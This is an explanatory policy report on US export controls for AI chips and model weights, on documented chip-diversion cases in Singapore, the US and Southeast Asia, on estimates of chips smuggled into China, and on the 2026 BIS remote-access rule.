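# Sharing information across borders on AI chip diversion and transfers of model weights

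## What is being moved, and who can see it?

AI chips are processors built for training or running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Manufacturers usually sell them inside servers, and a large data centre may hold many thousands of chips. Since October 2022 the United States, where the leading designers of these chips are based, has restricted who may receive the most powerful ones, mainly to limit China's access. Developers use the chips to train models. The most valuable part of a trained model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run the model.

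Chips, the companies that own them, and model weights all move between countries, and no single government or company sees the whole transfer. Sharing information across borders means getting a record or warning from whoever holds it to someone in another country who can act on it.

### Three examples

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or use that its authorisation did not cover. For example, a trading company in Southeast Asia might order a server, declare that a local data centre will use it, and then send it to a buyer in China whom US rules bar from having it. Diverted items often pass through a hub state, a country such as Singapore or Malaysia where companies sell, ship or host many chips.

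AI chips can come under new ownership without being moved. Suppose a company in Shenzhen buys a European AI start-up that runs several hundred American chips. The same engineers keep using the chips in the same place, but the start-up now has a Chinese ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership), and several US rules depend on where that parent has its headquarters.

Model weights can leave a country without being sold. For example, an engineer at an AI laboratory could copy the weights file of an unreleased model to a storage account abroad. The laboratory would still have its own copy and might not notice. In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, copying its behaviour without ever holding the weights file.

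### The legal terms

The most important controls here are American, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces them. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, so sending a file can count. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another of an item over which the United States claims authority. A transfer within a country is a change in the item's end use or end user, so it can happen without the item moving. An item that passes through other countries on the way counts as an export to its final destination, so a server sent to China through Singapore is an export to China.

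A licence is official permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. Many exports don't need one. BIS lists five types of facts that determine an exporter's obligations, including what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it. The end use, or what the recipient will do with the item, can trigger a licence requirement even when the item and the country alone would not. Officials may also carry out an end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm that an item's location and use match what the exporter declared. BIS has authority to carry out these checks abroad, both before it grants a licence and after shipment, though its regulations commit its officials to work within the host country's laws as far as possible.

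The Entity List names organisations that US officials reasonably believe are involved in activities against American national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Each entry specifies the items for which BIS requires a licence when the organisation is a party to the transaction, and the policy for reviewing licence applications. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides who goes on the list. It can also list an address without a name, for instance when several listed organisations share the address or BIS does not know the occupant's name.

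Many AI chips come out of factories in Asia and never enter the United States. American controls reach them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology. For AI chips the rule works in steps:

- The item must belong to one of the controlled categories of advanced chips, or of computers that contain them.
- It must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant where some essential equipment, testing equipment included, is itself such a product.
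- If both conditions hold, the item falls under US jurisdiction wherever in the world it is going. Whether it also needs a licence is a separate question.

A foreign-made chip that is under American jurisdiction stays under it after a manufacturer builds the chip into a foreign server, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A resale between two Asian companies can therefore break American law.

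The chip controls began on 7 October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of certain advanced chips, computers containing them and chip-making equipment. A year later BIS simplified the performance thresholds, extended the controls to more countries and changed its licensing policy to take account of where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and two more foreign direct product rules, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced controls on advanced closed-weight models and a new authorisation process for data centres abroad. BIS announced on 12 May 2025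 that it would rescind that rule, three days before companies had to comply, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by companies on the list, but in November it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026.

### Following one server

Many organisations each hold some information about an AI server's history. An American company designs the chip, a foundry in Taiwan fabricates it, and a specialist firm packages and tests it. A server maker installs it in a machine, a distributor sells the machine, a freight forwarder moves it, customs officers clear it, a data centre operator switches it on, and banks process the payments.

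The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is the fullest official account of what a seller can find out. It advises sellers to ask for the customer's name, address and line of business, where its ultimate parent is headquartered, the place of installation and the planned use. Sellers should also ask whether the customer will run the server itself, hold it in stock, resell it (and to whom) or rent out its computing power. These are recommendations, so they show what a careful seller could know, and many sellers may know much less.

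Foundries are at the other end of the supply chain and have their own procedures, which BIS expanded in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry deals with the company that designed the chip and may know little about who will use it. The Washington think tank CNAS noted in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

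The entries below marked "inferred" follow from each party's ordinary role in a sale, and actual records will vary by company and country.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it usually cannot see | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chip model, computing power, serial number, first buyer | Where the chip is after resale, unless software on it reports a location | CNAS on location; rest inferred |
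| Foundry and packager | The design customer, its location and ultimate parent; the characteristics of the finished chip | Whether the design customer is acting for someone else; who buys the servers | National Law Review on customer checks; rest inferred |
| Server maker | Serial numbers of server and chips, configuration, direct buyer, delivery address | What the buyer does after delivery | Inferred |
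| Distributor | Buyer, declared end user and end use, installation address, ultimate parent, if it asks | Whether the answers are true; later resales | BIS on what to ask; rest inferred |
| Freight forwarder | Sender, recipient, route, weight, declared contents | What is inside a sealed crate; who controls the recipient | Inferred |
| Customs office | Declared goods, value and destination at its own border | Movements in other countries; false labels on crates that it does not open | Inferred |
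| Data-centre operator | Installed servers, power use, cooling, account holders | Who stands behind an account holder; often, what the customer is computing | BIS on infrastructure and customers; rest inferred |
| Bank | Payer, payee, amount, date, stated purpose | Which chips the money bought and where they are | Inferred |

Records are weakest at resale, because once a distributor's customer passes a server on, the distributor's file names a company that no longer has it. To close this gap, CNAS proposed that BIS require notification of exports, re-exports and ownership transfers of controlled chips. CNAS also reviewed reports in which journalists interviewed Chinese sellers. Most of these sellers worked with several distributors, used shell companies overseas and relied on simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. Shell companies mislead distributors about who is buying,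 and false labels mislead forwarders and customs offices about what is being shipped.

Physical facts are harder to invent than company names. BIS tells sellers to obtain a written statement that the receiving data centre has the infrastructure for the servers, such as power, cooling and floor space, and recommends a site visit or an independent audit to confirm it. An order for servers that the building could not run is a warning sign. Electricity use may show that machines are running, but it cannot identify them. It is more useful alongside import records, and Malaysia may soon have both. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

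A company may also have a reason not to investigate, because several American controls apply only when a party has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. A seller who asks no questions might hope to stay within the law. BIS disallows that defence, at least on paper. Exporters may not "self-blind", and a customer's unwillingness to answer can be a red flag.

### Different traces

When goods are shipped, several parties keep their own records. An export declaration, a forwarder's waybill, an import entry and a data centre's inventory can all describe the same server. An investigator who compares two of these records may find that the server was exported to a data centre that never received it. But the two records are usually held in different countries, under different laws.

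Changes in ownership produce filings, such as entries in company registers and applications to the authorities that review foreign investment. Some of these are public, but they may not reveal the ultimate owner, because a chain of holding companies can run through several countries with different disclosure rules. BIS treats it as a red flag when a seller cannot determine where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

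Export law also doesn't clearly cover a takeover. The BIS definition of an export includes transferring ownership or control of a spacecraft to a foreign person, but it has no equivalent provision for chips. If the Shenzhen company leaves the start-up running the same servers for the same purpose, it is not obvious that the end use or the end user has changed. But if the start-up orders more American chips, the seller would have to consider the new parent company.

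A copied weights file may leave only a network log entry showing the time, volume of data and destination address. The laboratory, or the cloud company that hosts its systems, holds that log, and an intruder with enough access could delete it. No customs officer or freight forwarder handled the file, so there is no second record to check the log against. Lawful transfers can also leave no export record. Under the same BIS rules, sending unclassified technology or software with end-to-end encryption is not an export if the encryption meets set standards and the sender does not intentionally store the file in an arms-embargoed country, a group that includes China. BIS also withdrew its specific control on model weights in November 2026. When a server is moved, governments can look for inconsistencies among existing records, but with weights they depend much more on one company noticing the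 loss and choosing to report it.

### Smuggling and remote rental

A Chinese company can use American computing power without bringing a chip into China by renting time on servers in Malaysia and exchanging data and results over the internet. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that data centres in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented capacity to Chinese customers since the 2022 controls. Singh also relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. These projections are reported second-hand through Nikkei Asia.

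Public debate often treats the issue as smuggling, which moves a chip to a place or person that the law forbids. CNAS's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a very wide range. In an ordinary rental, the chip stays in the data centre that the exporter declared. Such rentals were generally lawful before November 2026. BIS warned in its 2025 guidance that a supplier or data centre might need a licence if it knew that a customer headquartered in China would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

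Large rentals of computing power can now be unlawful too, although the offence is still different from smuggling. Under a US rule of November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a company with Chinese headquarters, or a Chinese ultimate parent, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (roughly 16,000 TPP each), as The Vanguard USA reported, citing TechCrunch.

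Smuggling chips and renting out access to them are easy to confuse because a cloud provider can do either. In one of the two smuggling routes that CNAS modelled, smugglers set up a working cloud provider outside China, buy large numbers of chips in its name and re-export only some of them. Evidence about finished models does not distinguish smuggling from rental either. According to Singh, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. Even if he is right, the developers could have used smuggled chips at home or rented ones abroad.

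Different records are needed to tell the cases apart. Location verification, a technical method of confirming which country or region a chip is operating in, could show that a server has been moved to China. For a rented server, it would only confirm the declared address. Evidence of the rental is in the data centre's customer accounts and, if the customer is a shell company, in another country's ownership filings.

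## What do the known chip diversion cases show?

By November 2026 US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the current Trump administration, according to an official statement reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Courts have not yet reached a verdict on many of these allegations. The public record of four cases includes enough dates to show who had information about a shipment, when they had it and whom they told.

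### Singapore's fraud prosecution

An anonymous tip started the Singapore case. Police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with defrauding the companies that supplied the servers. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told reporters on 3 March that the tip did not come from a government and that the United States had made no request, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. Singapore has no duty to enforce American export controls, but false statements made in Singapore about where goods are going can be a crime there, as Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers* explains.

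Dell and Super Micro, two American server makers, had sold the servers to companies in Singapore, which shipped them to Malaysia. The suppliers had a promise about who would use the servers. Singapore could trace the servers only as far as Malaysia. Shanmugam said the servers probably contained controlled Nvidia chips and he did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said. He asked the United States for documents from the suppliers' side and Malaysia for details of any later movement.

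Sales figures did not show where the chips went. A February 2025 filing attributed 18% of Nvidia's revenue to Singapore, but Singapore's government said that only 1% of the company's chips physically came there for use in data centres, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*.

The case has since grown. Prosecutors allege that three executives of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore companies, conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. They also allege that another man, Li Ming, told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out.

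In November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of consenting to money laundering by two companies where he was a key officer, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The charge sheets list 917 servers, worth more than US$100 million, that the companies acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If the charges are correct, the sellers and buyers in Singapore had records of these resales while the manufacturers' files still named Aperia as the end user.

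Five people and six companies now face charges. Lawyers for Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aperia's former chief executive, and for Aperia's companies said their clients would contest every charge. They said the transactions required compliance with several countries' rules at a time of "regulatory flux", The Straits Times reported. Shi's lawyer said his client was cooperating. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The fraud charges depend on what the accused told the suppliers, so a conviction would not prove that any server reached China.

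### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. American investigators suspect that some of that hardware went on to China.

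The two governments published separate accounts in November 2026. Singapore's is in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, and the American one is in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Date | What happened | What Singapore and the US told each other |
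|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opened an investigation after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity | Nothing, by Singapore's account |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over server declarations | No foreign government had asked for the inquiry |
| May 2025 | Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Nothing, by Singapore's account |
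| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US officials carried out an end-use check in Singapore on 24 June | Singapore learned of the US interest on the day of the check |
| 12 November 2026 | Singapore published its findings so far | Singapore said that the US had given little help |
| 23 November 2026 | The US put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List | A day later, Singapore's prime minister said that the two governments were working on a way to share information |

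For at least four months, two governments were investigating the same company, and one did not know about the other's investigation. Singapore's police wanted to know where the servers had gone after Malaysia. The US Commerce Department was tracing sales and could ask Nvidia for its records.

Contact in June 2025 did not settle the matter. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that Singapore had asked the United States for information and "not all of it was forthcoming". The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that the newspaper asked the FBI and the Justice Department about this complaint. The FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department only pointed to an old press statement. It is therefore unclear what the United States withheld, or why.

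The main public evidence of diversion is that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press figures quoted by the research institute Epoch AI. US officials had noticed a similar mismatch between the company's imports and the capacity of its known data centres, Tom's Hardware reported. These figures don't show where the other roughly 50,000 processors are. Some could have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not counted. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office relayed a report that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Before the US listing, Malaysia's trade ministry had said that it saw no clear evidence of violations and would welcome credible information, according to Crypto News Navigator.

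The supply chain made the count harder. Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed bought servers through Aivres Systems, the US subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. A list of Nvidia's direct customers could have missed those purchases. Job titles were also unreliable. Alice Huang was a director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023, yet the US agencies described her as its chief executive when they interviewed her in June 2025.

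In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the server declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It also says it has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory all its processors. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company whose subsidiary Apex is also on the new list, says Apex never diverted controlled chips and that it will challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

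US authorities have not charged Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether the company knew its client and had made a robust effort to prevent leakage. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Nvidia has said it recently set up a committee to oversee export compliance and national security risks.

### Super Micro

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Super Micro is not a defendant, and the indictment refers to it only as "the U.S. Manufacturer".

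Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the company, which allegedly had them repacked and shipped to China, according to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*. The well-known $2.5 billion figure is the value of the servers the company bought in 2024 and 2025. The indictment gives a value for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when about $510 million of servers allegedly went to China.

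The paperwork named the buyer as the final destination, and two rounds of physical checks appeared to confirm this. Super Micro's compliance staff inspected servers at the buyer's sites, and a Commerce Department officer did the same in December 2025. According to the indictment, they saw replicas with the labels and serial numbers of machines that had already left for China. The labels matched the sales records but did not prove which machines were present. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that surveillance cameras had recorded people preparing the replicas. The inspectors evidently had not seen this footage, which would have exposed the deception.

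This weakness was publicly known a year before the Commerce inspection. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee in 2025 cited a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers had copied serial numbers from Super Micro servers when they had notice of an inspection. BIS also had doubts about the buyer. Epoch AI notes that the agency put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment made the allegations public.

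The three defendants are in different legal positions:

- Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is set for September 2027.
- Liaw pleaded not guilty. At the time of Sun's plea, his trial was due to start on 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.
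- Chang was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not settle what Liaw or Chang knew. Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it has cooperated with the government. In August 2026, it said an independent review had found that its current senior management did not know of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Press reports named Alibaba as a recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies.

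At least two other governments have an interest in Super Micro's sales. Taiwanese authorities are building their own case, and the company says it is working with them and with American authorities. Singapore is examining possible false declarations in server purchases, and its home affairs ministry said it had not received American help, particularly on Super Micro.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper is legally the clearest of the four cases because its central figure admitted guilt before the case became public. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, was arrested in May 2025 and convicted in November, and a court unsealed records of the case on 8 December, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over chips worth $160 million. Prosecutors said seizures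 had stopped roughly $100 million of further goods. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China.

Hsu bought Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. The shipping documents falsely described them as adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers, but the payment records were genuine and pointed to China. Hao Global had almost no assets of its own, and companies and individuals with ties to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired it more than $50 million.

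Prosecutors also announced the arrest of two people in New York and Virginia, whom they accuse of trying to mislabel chips bound for China and of having ties to the same logistics company. Hsu's plea does not prove these separate allegations. His lawyers declined to comment, and his sentencing was due on 18 February 2026. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026).

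### How many chips reach China?

Court cases cover only detected smuggling. Epoch AI tried to estimate the total in *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026, and concluded with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

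Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. Both used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many times to get a range of results.

Epoch AI began with a database of diversion cases from indictments and journalism, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived in China, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

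Epoch AI made an estimate based on resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers. The median result was about 700,000 chips.

It then averaged the two, giving more weight to diversion because several diversion cases include specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging random draws from them pushes the median up.

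The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of it, with a median of 25%. (A footnote gives the upper figure as 60%.) If the known cases amounted to 200,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be 250,000 at 80% detection and 2 million at 10%.

The estimate also depends heavily on two unresolved cases. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of the H100-equivalents in the database and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Small cases hardly change it. In a Florida prosecution described by Fortune (2026), a fake property company allegedly helped send 400 older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and the database counts these as 126 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI allowed for doubt about the large cases by modeling the number of diverted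 Megaspeed chips as anywhere from zero to 50,000 and assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers were diverted. The database also includes about 15,600 chips from the Singapore fraud case, although the servers' final destination is still unproven.

Other studies give very different totals, largely because they count different things:

| Study | What it counts | Period | Result |
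|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, smuggling model | All smuggled computing power, including an allowance for undetected cases | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 |
| CNAS | All smuggled chips, whatever their power | 2024 only | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median about 140,000 |
| C4ADS, trade records | Shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that appear in trade data | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million |
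| C4ADS, purchasing records | Restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million |

Most of the gap between Epoch AI's and CNAS's estimates disappears when they cover the same period and use the same unit. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, against 136,000 when it reran the comparison with CNAS's model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI based much of its resale method on the CNAS study and both rely on the same kind of reporting about Chinese sellers. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100 chips in December 2024. It called the marketplace data patchy and likely unreliable.

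C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used documents to trace shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly, which makes the individual finds more concrete but leaves out any shipment with a false label, such as Hsu's "adapter modules". The $13.4 million it found is about 0.5% of the Super Micro purchases alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

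Chinese universities have little reason to hide their purchases of restricted chips, because selling them is legal inside China. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found purchases at universities in six Chinese cities. Purchase records can show that the chips arrived, but not how they got there.

Comparing two countries' customs statistics can reveal more than either set does alone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It isn't proof, since customs offices can value the same goods differently or disagree about which country they came from. Identifying a specific shipment would require Malaysian and Chinese officials to compare individual customs entries,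 and China has no interest in helping to enforce controls directed against it.

### Would better sharing have helped?

In Operation Gatekeeper, foreign governments probably had little information to add, because the supplier, the shell company and the account receiving the money were all in the United States. Sharing between American banks and export officials would have been more useful, because a company with almost no assets had received more than $50 million from abroad and was exporting expensive hardware. The main foreign records belonged to the logistics company in Hong Kong, where American investigators could not count on help.

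Singapore's fraud investigators needed Malaysian records of where the servers went next. They could have used those records to answer Shanmugam's question about the final destination if the servers were described honestly when they left Malaysia. Earlier sharing between companies might have helped more. Dell, Super Micro and Asus each allegedly received a false assurance about the end user, and none of them could see what the others were selling to the same group. If Aperia's customers had had to register the servers with the manufacturers, the resales could have been discovered without a tip.

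In the Super Micro case, exchanging more serial numbers would not have helped, because the replicas carried the right ones. Information about the buyer's premises would have been more useful. Prosecutors say the buyer could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered, which a host government or landlord could check from the floor space and power supply. An early warning to other manufacturers about the BIS hold could also have stopped the buyer from turning to a new supplier, though there is no public evidence that it tried to. Sharing information also cannot easily correct for dishonest insiders. If the charges against Liaw and Chang are true, people inside Super Micro were helping to produce the false records that the company would have shared.

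Megaspeed is the strongest case for sharing information between governments. If Commerce had told Singapore about its suspicions in 2024, the police could have started investigating months earlier, perhaps while some of the people they now want to question were still in the country. Singapore and Malaysia could also have checked Nvidia's count of the processors at each site against import records. That might have cleared Megaspeed of some of the suspicion if the missing machines turned out to be in storage.

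But a lack of information does not explain why the United States took so long to act on its own. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Entity List decision came 17 months later. Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025. Reuters reported that the administration had held back more than 100 other listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, but did not say this was why Megaspeed's listing was delayed. The listing's effect is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that it lacks the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip without a licence is now illegal wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

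## What must companies record and report?

Since 19 November 2026, companies that sell AI chips abroad have had to find out much more about the data centres that install the chips and the customers who rent computing power there. These duties come from a BIS regulation titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it even while BIS accepts comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

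The rule controls chips and does not treat renting them out as an export in itself. BIS concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that serves certain customers on a large scale, or to start using chips already installed there for those customers. Data centres in the United States fall outside the rule because the chips in them have not been exported, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The rule therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips in the United States.

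### Licences for five countries

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose these five because it considers the risk of diversion higher there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

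BIS reviews these applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and how the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur can do little about the last two. Its chance of getting a licence depends partly on how much Malaysian officials help American ones, which gives Malaysia a commercial reason to share information.

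Other destinations face different tests:

| Where the chips are going | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| The five countries | Case by case |
| A data centre anywhere abroad that serves restricted customers above the threshold explained below | Case by case |
| China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, or companies with headquarters there | Presumption of denial, but case by case for certain less powerful chips going to China or Macau |
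| The United Arab Emirates, and countries on the US lists for national security or missile concerns | Presumption of approval, unless a stricter row applies |

A supplier does not need the five-country licence if the final recipient or user is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent. A sale to an American cloud company building a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, would qualify. The supplier must still report the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. If it delivers servers on Friday 29 January 2027, its report is due on Monday 1 February.

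Each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users. It must also give the product's name, stock code, export classification and TPP, as well as the quantity and date. National Law Review's list of required contents does not include serial numbers. Without them, BIS would know how many servers of a given model went to Johor, but it could not tell from the report alone whether a server found in Shenzhen was one of them.

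The exemption does not remove the other controls. An American-owned data centre in Johor still needs to monitor its customers. A company like Megaspeed, which has no American parent, would have to apply for a licence.

Under the rule, foundries and packaging firms must also check where a chip's designer is located and where the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Certain advanced chips need a licence for any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised their designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

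### Data centres with Chinese customers

Under the worldwide control on data centres, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that it does or will. A company counts as restricted here if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

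A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, counting each multiplication and each addition separately:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, which requires 95 servers with eight chips each. Fewer chips are enough if they are newer. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s would do, and these need four racks of 72. The calculation doesn't include time, so a week's access to 758 H100s counts the same as a year's.

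BIS adds together the computing power at "linked data centers". These are sites connected physically or digitally so that they can operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Common ownership alone does not meet that definition. Four invented rentals show the effect:

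| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company uses 400 H100s at one site | 6,332,800 | No |
| The same company uses 400 at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| The same company uses 400 at each of two unconnected sites | 6,332,800 at each | No |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies each use 400 at one site | 6,332,800 each; 12,665,600 together | Unclear |

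The last row is uncertain because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out, the rule does not make clear whether an operator must count separate restricted customers together. The answer matters a great deal to a cloud company with dozens of small Chinese clients.

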